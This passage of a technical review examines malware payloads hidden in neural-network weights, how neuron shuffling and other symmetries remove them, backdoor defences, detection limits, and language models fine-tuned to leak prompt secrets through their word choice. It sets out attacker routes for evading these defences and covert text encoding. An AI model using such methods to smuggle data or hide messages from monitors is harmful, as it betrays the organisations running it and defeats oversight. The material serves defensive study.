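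### What does tie a neuron to its place

A hidden neuron's position matters if part of the model depends on that position and the defender cannot change that part to match the new order. This can happen in several ways.

One is a fixed transform between layers, such as a Fourier transform taken across the neurons. Software computes it with a fast method that relies on the neurons' order. The defender could replace it with an ordinary matrix that includes the reordering, but this would be far slower. For 4,096 neurons, the fast method takes on the order of 49,000 operations, while a full matrix takes about 16.8 million multiplications. Lim and colleagues' σ-asymmetric image networks may present a similar problem, because they use a one-dimensional convolution in place of a general matrix F. If that convolution slides along the channels, the reordered version is no longer a convolution.

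The model's code may also generate constants that aren't in the checkpoint. The original transformer design, for example, marks each token's place in the text by adding values from computed waves to its vector, with different waves for different entries. A global permutation would have to reorder these waves too, which a defender cannot do by editing the weights alone. The defender would also need to change the code, or store the constants as an array and shuffle it. The same applies to a W-asymmetric network if its code regenerates the fixed values with a random number generator each time the model loads.

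Inputs and outputs with set meanings also fix the positions of weights, but in most networks they do so only on the input side of the first layer and the output side of the last. In a network with no hidden neurons, they fix the position of every weight. A classifier that multiplies the pixels of a 224 × 224 colour image by a single matrix to score 1,000 classes has about 150 million weights, or 602 MB at four bytes each, and no permutation symmetry. It satisfies Gilkarov and Dubin's condition exactly and could hold a large payload, but it would classify images poorly.

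The last case is a layer with very few units to reorder, like the small groups of attention heads described earlier. At the extreme, a convolutional layer with one input channel and one output channel has no channels to reorder. *Universal Neural Functionals* notes that reordering the positions inside a filter would change what the network computes. But such a layer can hold little hidden data. With the usual 3 × 3 filters and 20 hidden bits per weight, a 1 MB payload would need more than 44,000 of these layers.

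Some designs restrict the order of channels without fixing it. Group normalisation, for instance, rescales channels in small sets that have to stay together. With 64 channels in 32 pairs, the defender can reorder the pairs and swap the channels within each one. This constraint reduces the uncertainty about the order from 296 bits to about 150, which is still far too much to guess blindly.

### Inserted steps and the record they leave

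Inserting a reordering step overcomes most of these obstacles, because the parts that depend on position still receive their values in the original order. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues argue that their method works for any layer built from matrix multiplications or convolutions, including recurrent and attention layers.

Their steps come after each layer and allow the defender to shuffle its rows. A second step before the layer would allow the columns to move as well. If Q is the permutation of the columns, the layer computes

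Pᵀ(PWQᵀ)Qx = Wx.

This would protect a layer with a single output neuron, which has only one row but may have thousands of columns. It would also shuffle both the rows and the columns of the large pixel classifier above. The one-channel convolution would still be unprotected.

In a σ-asymmetric network, the defender has to treat the matrix F inside the nonlinearity as another layer, because a supplier could have put the payload there. Restoring the neurons' order before the nonlinearity keeps the model working but leaves F unchanged.

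The main drawbacks are still that the model runs more slowly and contains a record of every shuffle while it runs. A compensated shuffle leaves no such record, because the defender can discard the permutation. Discarding the permutation doesn't remove the labels in an asymmetric network, which are a different kind of clue.

A defender can combine the two methods, using compensated shuffles wherever they are mathematically possible and inserted steps only around the parts that depend on position. This should add less overhead than inserting a step after every layer and expose fewer of the permutations. Nobody appears to have measured the combination.

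| Feature of the network | Compensated shuffle | Inserted reordering steps |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent layers, or a tied stack with separate input and output matrices | Works | Work |
| Masks and fixed weights stored in the file | Works if they move too | Work |
| Constants generated in code | Needs a change to the code | Work |
| Fixed transform across neurons | Needs a slower general matrix | Work |
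| One matrix between fixed inputs and outputs | Fails | Work |
| One channel in and one channel out | Fails | Fail |

*"Works" means that the defender can move the weights without changing the model's function. It doesn't rule out an extractor that recovers the original order.*

### What the attacker would have to give up

A supplier can make a network formally asymmetric just by declaring some weights fixed, but this does not help the attacker. An architecture that actually obstructs reordering usually has to be trained in that form, and there is little evidence about how well such models perform at scale. The largest asymmetric network in Lim and colleagues' experiments had about 32 million trainable weights, a small fraction of the number in Llama-3.2-1B.

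The slower training and lower accuracy described in the previous section would count against such a model, though the size of these drawbacks varies. On the paper-citation task, both of Lim and colleagues' asymmetric designs reached about 70.1 per cent validation accuracy, compared with 71.6 per cent for the ordinary network. The σ-asymmetric design was also less stable, as 24 of 300 training runs with varied settings failed completely, while none of the ordinary or W-asymmetric runs did. An attacker could choose milder settings, but someone choosing between models would still have a reason to prefer the ordinary one.

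An unusual architecture also makes a malicious model harder to disguise. Wood and Stringer describe suppliers who pass off a malicious model as a fine-tuned or quantised version of a trusted one, or who imitate a well-known organisation. A model presented as a fine-tune of Llama must have Llama's architecture, which allows neurons to be reordered.

Gilkarov and Dubin cite Llama-3.2-1B's 2.1 million downloads in one month of 2025 as evidence of its popularity, so their method applies to a model that many people use. That figure is weak evidence about targeted attacks, which may need only one victim. Specialists sometimes choose an unfamiliar network because it suits their data. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues also think an attacker could attract a large audience by advertising an image generator that rivals the best available and runs on a home computer. A network's unpopularity probably does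 more to limit how far an attack spreads than to protect any particular organisation.

Reviewers could see that the architecture was unusual from a simple plot of the weights. In Lim and colleagues' networks, the fixed weights were so much larger than the trained ones that the two would appear as separate groups. This would not prove that the model contained a payload.

A clearer warning sign is the code that the supplier normally has to provide to keep the masks and fixed values separate, or to use a special nonlinearity. Standard libraries can run a W-asymmetric network delivered as ordinary layers, but then the standard shuffle works on it. Wood and Stringer's defence depends on loading the weights without running any code that comes with them, and they suggest using a sandbox or separating the weight files from the rest. Running the supplier's code without such precautions is a more serious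 risk than leaving the neurons unshuffled, because the code could do harm without any payload in the weights.

### How the escape route fares against each defence

A network with few symmetries best protects a payload against software that handles only familiar architectures. NeuPerm looks for particular sequences of layers, and Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues' algorithm looks for standard convolutional and ordinary layers. Either could skip a custom layer and leave its payload intact. A tool that reordered the trainable weights but not the mask and fixed values would change the model's outputs. Comparing the outputs before and after treatment would reveal that mistake, but not a skipped layer. To find skipped layers, the defender has to check which arrays were reordered.

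Wood and Stringer acknowledge that each new architecture needs its own neutralisation tool, though they think software could find the permissible reorderings automatically by analysing a model's computation graph. Kozyra and Bronstein's program already does something similar for ordinary networks. But a program that searches only for automorphisms would find none in a W-asymmetric network, so it would have to treat the masks and fixed values as movable too.

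A W-asymmetric or σ-asymmetric design gives a payload no lasting protection against a compensated shuffle adapted to the architecture, unless the extractor can use the fixed values to recover the original order. An attacker would do better with a fixed transform or a network that has no hidden neurons. The defender can handle both by inserting reordering steps, so the attacker would have to find the permutations in the running model or rely on the defender rejecting the steps because they slow it down.

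An attacker who faces only NeuPerm does not need any of these designs, because NeuPerm leaves enough weights in place in an ordinary Llama model to hold a payload.

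## Can hidden content survive reordering in an ordinary network?

Wood and Stringer's shuffle moves every weight in a language model, so no payload can stay in place. But it changes only the weights' positions. An attacker with an ordinary network could try to work out each neuron's original position, store data in the order of the neurons instead of in their weights, or build the content into the model's behaviour.

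### Recognising neurons by their weights

A neuron keeps its incoming weights when it is moved, so those weights may identify it. *Find the Lady* (AAAI 2024) used them to restore the order of shuffled neurons, a step called re-synchronisation, so that owners could read their watermarks again.

Neurons with redundant outputs can still be told apart by their weights, although redundancy seemed likely to make this difficult. In VGG-16, an image classifier, the researchers found two neurons whose outputs had a cosine similarity of 1 but whose weights had a similarity of only −0.02. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists of numbers. It is 1 if one list is a positive multiple of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The similarity between the two neurons' weights was about what chance would produce, since two unrelated lists of n numbers typically have a similarity of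 about 1/√n in magnitude, or 0.02 for the 2,304 weights in each of that layer's filters.

The method matches each neuron in the original layer with the most similar one in the shuffled layer. This works even when the weights are heavily damaged. Adding random noise as large as the weights lowers a neuron's similarity to its original from 1 to about 0.71, which is still far above the 0.02 expected by chance.

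Two simpler methods failed. The first was to rank neurons by the overall size of their weights. The smallest gap in size between neurons was only about 0.00001, so lowering the precision of the weights scrambled the ranking before it affected the model's accuracy. The second was to find a single input that would make every neuron respond with a different strength. After 1 per cent more training, this method put only 10 per cent of the neurons back in place.

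The similarity method was tested on nine networks for image classification, image segmentation, object detection and video compression. In each network, the second-to-last layer was shuffled and the weights were altered.

| Alteration | Networks with every neuron restored | Lowest share of neurons restored |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning for up to 10% of the original training time | 9 of 9 | 100% |
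| Noise as large as the layer's own spread | 8 of 9 | 75.7% |
| 8 bits per weight | 8 of 9 | 98.4% |
| 4 bits per weight | 7 of 9 | 85.5% |
| 2 bits per weight | 5 of 9 | 9.9% |
| Pruning 91% of the layer's weights | 6 of 9 | 65.9% |
| Pruning 99% of the layer's weights | 1 of 9 | 25.9% |

The method could often restore the order of the neurons even when the model was no longer useful. At four bits per weight, all four classifiers trained on the full ImageNet collection got more than 96 per cent of images wrong, yet the method still returned every neuron to its original position. The researchers also tested it on an established watermarking scheme and found that restoring the order made the watermark readable again after shuffling had made it unreadable.

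*Find the Lady* tested only that watermarking scheme and did not try to recover a payload. Its method also needs the original weights. An owner can keep a copy, but an extractor would need that copy on the victim's machine. For the large layer in the *EvilModel* experiment, the copy would take up about 105 MB, nearly three times the size of the hidden malware. A short description of each neuron would be more practical, but the compact ranking method was fragile. A third method, which learned a separate input to identify each neuron, withstood the alterations but took up more space than the model.

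Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues suggest a way to avoid needing a copy. The supplier could sort each layer by its values before hiding the payload, and the extractor could sort it again after a shuffle. They did not test this and were unsure whether it would survive retraining or pruning. Hiding the payload also changes the values used for sorting, so the second sort may produce a different order.

They also suggest repeating the same piece of the payload in every neuron, so that the neurons' order doesn't matter. At one bit per weight, this reduces the capacity of a layer of 4,096 neurons with 4,096 inputs each from about 2.1 MB to 512 bytes. A defender can also destroy the repeated piece by reordering the weights within each neuron. NeuPerm does this in plain chains of layers, and the global permutation does it in many of a language model's matrices.

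### Changing values as well as positions

A defender can make neurons harder to recognise by changing their weights as well as their order. Parameter symmetries other than reordering allow this without changing what the model computes, but Gilkarov and Dubin left them to future work.

The simplest option, rescaling ReLU neurons as described in the first section, does little on its own against most hiding methods. It leaves every sign unchanged, so data stored in signs survives. Doubling a floating-point weight normally changes only its exponent bits, so data in the low-order bits also survives, although scaling by most other factors would corrupt it.

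Scaling a neuron's incoming weights also leaves their direction unchanged, so the similarity method still recognises the neuron. *Find the Lady* raises this as a danger to the owner. In its experiment, multiplying some weights without compensating in the next layer stopped a vision model from detecting pedestrians, although the similarity was still 1. The owner can detect and correct such a change by checking the overall size of each neuron's weights, and an extractor with a copy of the original weights could do the same. If the defender scales several consecutive layers, a neuron's incoming weights change by different factors, so their direction changes, but an extractor might be able to work out those factors one layer at a time.

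Rotation changes the weights more thoroughly. Suppose that V is the value matrix of an attention head and O is the part of the output matrix that belongs to it. For any invertible matrix A, the defender can replace V with AV and O with OA⁻¹, because

OA⁻¹AV = OV.

Each new weight mixes several old ones, so signs and digits change and individual rows become unrecognisable. Queries and keys allow a similar change, but Fernandez and colleagues point out that rotary embeddings restrict it to rotating and scaling particular pairs of entries. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) adds that the available symmetries also depend on whether a model normalises its queries and keys, and on where it places its other normalisation layers, so a defender must check each architecture separately.

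The inner neurons of an MLP layer can't be mixed in this way because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately. In Llama-style models, however, the defender could rotate the vector x that runs through the residual connections. A rotation R preserves the vector's length, and therefore the root mean square used in normalisation. The defender would first merge each normalisation layer's stored numbers into the matrices that follow it. The algebra is then the same as for the global permutation, with R in place of P. The rotation changes the values in every matrix that reads from x or adds to it, but an extractor with a full copy of the original weights could still estimate the rotation and undo it.

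Watermark researchers already treat such changes as threats. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) considers attacks that use permutations, scaling and invertible matrices. But no one appears to have tested scaling or rotation as a way to destroy a hidden payload.

The other option is to store the weights at lower precision, which changes the model's function slightly. Dubin tested this only on payloads in low-order bits, not on MaleficNet. Lower precision does little to stop an extractor from identifying neurons by comparing them with a copy of the original weights. At eight bits per weight, the similarity method restored every neuron in eight of the nine networks and all but about one in 64 neurons in the ninth.

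A defender could train a model to tolerate low precision to prepare it for quantisation. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues warn that an attacker could use the same training to make room for more hidden data.

### Data stored in the order itself

A shuffle is hard to guess because the neurons have many possible orders, but this also lets the order carry a message. The attacker's uncertainty, counted earlier in bits, is also the amount of data a supplier can store by choosing an order. Three neurons have six possible orders, which is enough to encode any two-bit message.

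Wood and Stringer built a method called PermaNet on this principle. Its extractor works out a standard order from the neurons' weights and compares it with the order in the checkpoint, so it doesn't need a copy of the original model. PermaNet leaves the model's function unchanged in exact arithmetic, needs no retraining, and uses the same extractor for every payload. According to Wood and Stringer, every earlier method lacks at least one of these advantages.

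They calculated how much data the order could hold in several language models.

| Model | Order of embedding columns | Order of inner MLP neurons | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama | 2.4 KB | 171 KB | 173 KB |
| Mistral 7B | 5.4 KB | 709 KB | 714 KB |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.6 KB | 2,779 KB | 2,783 KB |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.8 KB | 3,832 KB | 3,844 KB |

The inner neurons provide nearly all the capacity because each MLP layer can have its own order, while the whole model shares one order of embedding columns. GPT-OSS 20B has an unusually high capacity for its size because each of its 768 experts can have a separate order. CodeLlama 34B is larger but has only 48 MLP layers, and its total capacity is about 1.7 MB.

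These capacities are tiny compared with the models, but large enough for real malware. Mistral 7B takes up about 14 GB at two bytes per weight, roughly 20,000 times as much as the data that the order of its neurons can hold. The smallest of the malware samples that Hitaj and colleagues embedded with MaleficNet would fit in the neuron order of TinyLlama, and all of them would fit in that of GPT-OSS 20B.

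Wood and Stringer tested the full capacity of Mistral 7B with a harmless animated image of 703,718 bytes, padded to 714,470 bytes. They recovered the image perfectly from the altered checkpoint. After applying a fresh shuffle, they could no longer recover it. The model's top-ranked next token matched the original model's at 98.70 per cent of positions with the image inside and 98.75 per cent after its removal. Both figures are typical of a random shuffle at that precision.

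This test used only one image and one model, but there is also a general reason to expect the removal to work. If the defender chooses uniformly among all possible orders, the final order is equally likely to be any of them, whatever the supplier's message was, so it contains no information about the message. Using a derangement instead leaks only a bit or two, far too little to recover a useful payload.

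A payload written into the weights' values survives a shuffle, and an extractor that restores the neurons' original order can read it. With PermaNet, the values are the same whatever the message is, and only the order of the neurons records it. A shuffle replaces that order, so recognising the neurons doesn't help the attacker recover the message.

### Shuffling the right axis

A matrix has an order of rows and an order of columns, and a supplier can store data in either or both. In the three-neuron network from the first section, the first weight matrix had rows (1, 2), (3, −1) and (0, 4). Swapping the columns gives (2, 1), (−1, 3) and (4, 0). Every weight has moved, but each row still contains the same numbers and the rows are in the same order. An extractor that identifies each row by the numbers it contains, whatever order those numbers are in, can still read a message stored in the order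 of the rows.

Wood and Stringer's extractor works this way, so shuffling the columns doesn't remove data stored in the order of the rows. The global permutation alone is therefore not enough against PermaNet, even though it moves every weight in TinyLlama. It replaces the shared order of the embedding columns but not the order of the inner neurons, which holds nearly 99 per cent of PermaNet's capacity.

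NeuPerm has the opposite weakness, because it shuffles the inner neurons but leaves the shared order of the embedding columns unchanged. A payload of up to 2.4 KB in TinyLlama or 11.8 KB in Llama 3.3 70B could therefore survive. Removing all PermaNet data requires shuffling both the inner neurons and the embedding columns.

The same reasoning applies to other symmetries. Fernandez and colleagues note that if someone tries to remove a watermark using one symmetry, the mark will still be present in the others. Wood and Stringer think these other symmetries could also hold more payload data. For instance, a supplier might store data in the sizes of a model's neurons, and shuffling the neurons would not erase it. The defender would have to randomise the sizes too.

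PermaNet is much more fragile than MaleficNet when the weights' values change. Wood and Stringer say that it doesn't survive pruning or quantisation, but they report no test of this. The extractor must compute exactly the same standard order as the supplier, and rounding the weights can swap neurons in that order or make two of them identical. PermaNet decodes each complete order as one large number, so a few misplaced neurons can change much of the message.

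Wood and Stringer suggest that a future version could tolerate such changes by using a less sensitive way of sorting neurons or a different way of turning their order into numbers. Quantisation might then fail to remove the payload. A fresh shuffle of the right axis would still remove it, because shuffling replaces the message however the extractor reads it.

### Content in what the model computes

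No reordering can remove content that is part of the model's behaviour. Suppose that f is the original model, f′ is the treated one, and a procedure R recovers the content m from the model's answers to the queries x₁, …, xₖ. If f′(x) = f(x) for every input x, then

R(f′(x₁), …, f′(xₖ)) = R(f(x₁), …, f(xₖ)) = m.

This is also true if each query depends on earlier answers, because the two models give the same answer at every step. The proof isn't specific to permutations, so it also applies to scaling, rotation, inserted reordering steps and any other change that preserves the function exactly. Rounding errors make a real shuffled model slightly different, but a defender can't rely on them to remove behaviour that training has built in.

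In *Shuffling is Not Enough*, Kim and Lee (2026) studied a related confidentiality problem, in which a server tries to keep a model private by shuffling each layer's outputs and adding a little noise before returning them to a user. For a layer with d inputs, d + 1 queries were enough to recover an exact summary of the layer that doesn't depend on the order of its outputs. They recovered these summaries for every such layer of a small ResNet with 5,712 queries and no errors. The summaries can identify a model or show which model it came from, and noise strong enough to hide them would make the model useless. Although this work doesn't concern malware, it shows how much information can remain available when only the order is secret.

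Backdoors are the clearest example of harmful content in a model's function. A backdoored classifier works normally until an image contains a particular trigger, such as a small patch, and then gives the answer the attacker chose. Unlike a payload, a backdoor doesn't need an extractor, because the model produces the harmful behaviour itself. Shuffling the neurons doesn't change the normal answers or the response to the trigger.

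### What a backdoor defence adds to reordering

Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) use reordering against backdoors in *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, but only to prepare for further training. They copy the backdoored model and reorder the copy's neurons to differ as much as possible from those in the same positions in the original. They point out that this step doesn't change the model's output for any input.

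They then train a curve between the two sets of weights. If θ₁ is the original set and θ₂ is the reordered one, the points on the curve are

(1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ₃ + t²θ₂,

where t runs from 0 to 1. Training adjusts θ₃ so that models along the curve perform well on clean images. The researchers choose the model at t = 0.4, which combines 36 per cent of θ₁, 48 per cent of θ₃ and 16 per cent of θ₂. Mixing mismatched neurons disrupts the old behaviour, and training on clean images restores only the normal part.

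The model at this point is also less accurate on clean images. To recover some accuracy, the researchers reorder its neurons to match the original's, train a second curve between the two models and again choose the point at t = 0.4. In the main classifier tests, they repeated the whole process three times, using 5 per cent of the clean training data.

The table shows the results for two attacks. BadNet uses a small patch as its trigger, while Blended lays a faint pattern over the whole image. Attack success is the share of images containing the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. The last column shows the results for an older method without reordering, which trains a curve between the backdoored model and a slightly fine-tuned version of it.

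| Images and attack | Accuracy before and after | Attack success before and after | Attack success after the older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNet, 5% of training images altered | 92.6%, 89.2% | 88.7%, 1.9% | 7.6% |
| CIFAR-10, Blended, 1% altered | 93.8%, 91.1% | 94.9%, 12.5% | 93.1% |
| ImageNet100, BadNet, 0.5% altered | 84.3%, 80.2% | 99.8%, 0.2% | 99.7% |
| ImageNet100, Blended, 0.5% altered | 84.4%, 76.6% | 94.3%, 12.6% | 95.0% |

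In all their main tests on these two image collections, Peng and colleagues reduced attack success to below 15 per cent, their chosen threshold for a successful defence. On ImageNet100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, the defence usually lowered accuracy by 4 to 9 percentage points. The older method's failures suggest that reordering makes the training much more effective, but the new method also uses more curves and more rounds, so the comparison isn't exact.

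Peng and colleagues prove that reordering raises an upper limit on the loss for images containing the trigger. A higher limit allows the loss to rise but doesn't guarantee that it will, so the evidence that the method removes backdoors comes mainly from the experiments.

They did not test whether the method also destroys hidden payloads. It changes the weights' values, which would probably corrupt data in low-order bits. But the model at the end of each round takes 36 per cent of its weights' values directly from the model at the start, in the same positions. A MaleficNet payload might therefore survive in weakened form, and a defender worried about both threats would still need to shuffle the finished model.

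## Can hidden content be detected instead of destroyed?

The defences described so far treat every model as if it carried a payload. A reliable detector would let a defender leave clean models alone and identify suppliers to avoid. Gilkarov and Dubin argued for detection in *Model X-Ray* (2024), a year before they published NeuPerm. They pointed out that altering a model can have unwanted side effects, and that detection may still work on payloads built to survive alteration.

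A detector has to tell altered weights from normal ones without knowing the payload and usually without the original model. A defender who has the original can compare the two files and find every change, but fine-tuning or quantisation may have caused those changes. Without the original, the defender needs to know what normal weights look like, which Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues say is harder to define for networks than for images and documents. They add that an attacker can encrypt a payload before hiding it, so that it resembles random noise.

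Ordinary antivirus software is little help because it looks for suspicious bytes in a file. Wood and Stringer note that a scanner would have to repeat the extractor's whole calculation to find a payload stored with PermaNet, their method of hiding data in the order of neurons. They know of no general-purpose scanner that could do this.

### False alarms on a large hub

Nobody knows how many infected models exist, but suppose a hub holds 100,000 models, 20 of them carry payloads, and a detector catches 18 of the 20. The detector's usefulness then depends mostly on how often it flags a clean model.

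| False-alarm rate | Clean models flagged | Infected models flagged | Share of flagged models that are infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,999 | 18 | 0.4% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 18 | 1.8% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 18 | 64% |

At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, someone would have to investigate more than 1,000 models to find 18 infected ones. The same detector would score about 95 per cent on a test with equal numbers of clean and infected models, which would hide this problem. A tester would also need about 30,000 clean models to be 95 per cent confident that a detector's false-alarm rate was below 0.01 per cent, even if it raised no false alarms on any of them.

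*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) gives a real example of a detector that flags too much. The paper presents a system that identifies malicious models by what they do at runtime, which found 41 confirmed cases in a scan of Hugging Face. One of the existing scanners used for comparison flagged every file as suspicious with the same confidence score, including a harmless model, so its results were useless for telling malicious files from harmless ones.

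The 41 cases are not a count of payloads hidden in weights. For instance, one model supposedly needed about 300 MB of weights, but its weight file was only 10.2 kB.

### Detectors for altered low-order bits

Gilkarov and Dubin (2023), in *Steganalysis of AI Models LSB Attacks*, built what they describe as the first detectors for data hidden in the low-order bits of weights. They used large collections of small image classifiers with about 2,000 weights each. For each value of X from 1 to 23, they made an infected copy of every classifier by overwriting the lowest X bits of each weight with malware. A 32-bit weight has 23 fraction bits, so the largest value of X overwrote all of them.

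A payload is hard to detect when X, the number of bits overwritten in each weight, is small, because many weights don't change. Each new bit matches the old one about half the time, so a weight stays exactly the same with a probability of about 1/2^X. When X is 1, about half the weights stay the same and the rest change by a tiny amount.

One of the detectors used an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress normal sets of weights and rebuild them. Altered weights should be harder to rebuild. With all 23 bits overwritten, this detector classified 85 to 99 per cent of the networks correctly, depending on their training images. With 21 bits, its accuracy was only 51 to 58 per cent, where guessing would give 50. A classifier that worked on the weights directly did better, with consistently good results from 18 bits upwards. But Song and colleagues found that overwriting more than about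 20 bits can also damage the model.

These detectors needed about 40,000 training models and worked on only one architecture at a time. *Model X-Ray* reduced that number to six, three clean and three infected. It turns a model into a picture by splitting each 32-bit weight into four bytes and making each byte a grey pixel. A small network learns to convert each picture into a list of numbers, so that the lists for clean models are close to one another and far from those for infected models. A new model gets the label of the group its list is closer to.

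The researchers measured payload size by embedding rate, the share of the model's bits that the payload occupies. Overwriting 8 of every 32 bits gives a rate of 25 per cent. On the small classifiers, the new method was 85 to 100 per cent accurate at rates from 25 to 56 per cent, where the earlier detectors had failed.

Gilkarov and Dubin also tested the detector on well-known image networks whose designs it had not seen in training. For networks with up to 10 million weights, the best version made no mistakes when at least 6 bits of each weight (19 per cent) had been overwritten. For networks with 10 to 100 million weights, it was at least 70 per cent accurate from 6 bits and made no mistakes from 16. With 2 bits overwritten (6 per cent), the best version was only about 55 to 65 per cent accurate, although Gilkarov and Dubin say that the method works at rates as low as this in some cases.

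The tests on smaller well-known networks used five clean models. Raising no false alarms on five models is consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as 45 per cent. The payloads were also easier to find than a careful attacker's would be, because the researchers filled every weight in the model, repeating the malware if it was too short. An attacker could instead encrypt the payload and put it in a single layer. The method was designed for image networks with 32-bit weights, whereas language models usually store their weights in 16 bits or fewer.

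### Do these detectors work on MaleficNet?

Gilkarov and Dubin also tested *Model X-Ray* on MaleficNet payloads, using three clean networks and 13 infected ones. They reported accuracies between 64 and 80 per cent for six detectors. Labelling all 16 networks as infected would have been 81 per cent accurate, but would have raised a false alarm on every clean one.

The six were also the best of more than a thousand trained detectors, and the researchers picked them partly for their accuracy on these same 16 networks. With so many detectors and so few test networks, some detectors will do well by luck. The result is a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't show that anyone can reliably detect MaleficNet.

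The two 2025 papers on reordering differ sharply on how well detection works. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues write that no publicly available method successfully detects stegomalware in neural networks. In the NeuPerm paper, Gilkarov and Dubin say their own detectors "generalize well to unseen attacks such as MaleficNet", but add that training the detectors is complex and tailored to a particular attack.

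The claim by Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues is too strong if taken literally, because *Model X-Ray*, whose code is public, can detect heavy overwriting of low-order bits in image networks. But they were mainly concerned with MaleficNet and with detection reliable enough to use as a defence, and the evidence supports them on both. NeuPerm's description of the MaleficNet results is too generous. No later detector appears to be better than *Model X-Ray* at finding payloads in weights.

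### Measuring how detectable a payload is

The cryptographer Christian Cachin proposed a general measure of how well hidden data can escape detection, which Wood and Stringer apply to neural networks. It compares how often each possible file would occur among clean files, P(x), with how often it would occur among files carrying hidden data, Q(x). The measure is the divergence between the two:

D = Σ P(x) log₂[P(x)/Q(x)].

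If the two distributions are identical, D is zero and the hiding method is perfectly secure. Any detector would then flag the same share of clean and altered files, so one that caught 90 per cent of the altered files would also flag 90 per cent of the clean ones. If D is small but not zero, a detector that never raises a false alarm must miss at least a fraction 2^(−D) of the altered files.

Suppose, for example, that a certain bit is 1 in half of clean weights and in 60 per cent of altered ones. For a single weight, D is 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.4), or about 0.03, so a detector with no false alarms would miss at least 98 per cent of altered weights. For independent weights the divergences add up, so 1,000 such weights give about 29, and the minimum miss rate falls almost to zero. This is one reason a payload that fills a whole model is easier to detect than a small one.

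The same measure applies to data stored in the order of neurons. A two-bit message stored in the order of three neurons uses only four of the six possible orders. If all six are equally likely in clean models, a third of clean models will have an order the attacker never uses. For each of the two unused orders, P is 1/6 and Q is 0, which makes D infinite. A defender who knew the unused orders could accept only models that had one of them. This would block every infected model, but also two-thirds of the clean ones.

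Larger layers have the same kind of gap, because the number of possible orders is almost never an exact power of two. But the defender can find the gap only by knowing how the extractor works out its standard order, and Wood and Stringer show that an attacker can make that calculation depend on a secret key. Without the key, the defender can't tell which orders are unused. An infected model's order then looks as random as any other, so D is zero if clean orders are random too.

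Wood and Stringer also suggest a test based on rounding errors. They think a model's original neuron order probably gives the best performance, so a model that performs like a typical shuffled one might be suspicious. They did not try this test, because a fresh shuffle removes the payload whether or not it has been detected. They conclude that defenders should neutralise models rather than rely on detection.

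### Are clean orders really random?

The result of zero depends on every order being equally likely in clean models. Wood and Stringer say they know of no bias towards particular orders, but they report no measurements.

There is a good argument that they are right about ordinary layers trained from scratch. Training usually starts from random weights drawn in the same way for every neuron, and treats all the neurons in a layer alike. Swapping two neurons' starting weights would therefore only swap their positions in the trained layer, so every order is equally likely.

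The argument doesn't cover every model. A developer who removes the least important neurons might leave the rest sorted by importance, and one who enlarges a network by copying neurons might leave the copies in a regular pattern. In the asymmetric networks described earlier, the fixed weights make each position different from the start.

Fine-tuned versions of public models are a more important exception. Fine-tuning normally leaves each neuron in its place, so the neurons should be in the same order as in the public model. Wood and Stringer assume that the defender doesn't have the original model, but if an attacker presents a malicious model as a fine-tune of a public one, everyone has access to the original. A defender could match the neurons of the two models by their weights, as *Find the Lady* did for watermarks, and check whether the order had changed.

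A changed order would not prove that the model contained a payload, because an honest supplier might have shuffled the neurons as a precaution. The check would also miss payloads stored in the values of the weights. Wood and Stringer's advice is therefore sound, even though their assumption isn't always true.

A detector could still help a defender decide how to treat a model. In a European patent application, Dubin and Gilkarov describe a system that estimates the probability of hidden data and alters the model accordingly. But a payload the detector misses could get the mildest treatment.

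### Language models that hide data in their text

Detection has made more progress on a different threat, in which a language model leaks secrets through the text it writes. An organisation might run a model on its own computers, give it confidential information and publish some of its answers. If an attacker has fine-tuned the model, its choice of words can encode a secret from the prompt, which the attacker can recover from the published text alone. Reordering neurons can't prevent this, because it doesn't change the model's behaviour.

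In *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026) studied a version that divides the model's vocabulary into two groups. Each token the model writes represents a 0 or a 1, depending on its group, so 32 tokens can carry a four-letter secret. In their most successful case, a version of Ministral-8B encoded all 32 bits correctly for 78 per cent of new secrets.

Hidden messages in text are usually detected by measuring how far the text's statistics differ from normal. But any fine-tuning changes a model's statistics, and most of the altered models stayed within the range that heavy fine-tuning can produce. Westphal and colleagues also calculated that a model could, in principle, hide 10 bits in each token with a divergence of only about 0.04 bits per token. Their calculation optimistically assumes that the token the attacker needs is always the model's second choice. Hiding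 10 bits means dividing the vocabulary into 1,024 groups, and the best token in the required group would often be much less likely than the second choice.

Probes of the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, gave a clearer signal. A linear probe is a simple formula, used here to predict the secret from these activations. The defender puts known secrets into test prompts and checks whether the probe can recover them more easily from the suspect model than from the original. Westphal and colleagues tested 1,000 secrets on versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B. In the last layer, probes predicted 95 to 100 per cent of the encoded bits for most of the altered models, compared with about 60 per cent for the originals.

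Those probes require the defender to know how the attacker turns secrets into bits. Another kind doesn't need this knowledge, because it predicts the secret's position in the model's own representation of words. It also separated altered models from the originals, although less sharply. Both kinds still worked when a quarter of the fine-tuning data was ordinary instructions, which make an altered model more useful and so more likely to be adopted. The bit probes reached at least 96 per cent in 15 of 16 such models.

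In a follow-up, *Now You (Still) See Me*, Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026) tried two kinds of probe, a linear probe and a small neural network, on five altered models. They scored each probe by how closely its predictions matched the secrets, and chose a threshold for each layer that the original model's score would exceed by chance 5 per cent of the time. They counted a model as detected only if its score exceeded the threshold in every layer they examined.

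| Altered model | Secrets encoded perfectly | Linear probe | Neural-network probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40.0% | Detected | Detected |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.5% | Detected | Missed |
| Ministral-8B | 61.5% | Detected | Detected |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.5% | Missed | Detected |
| Phi-4-14B | 37.5% | Detected | Detected |

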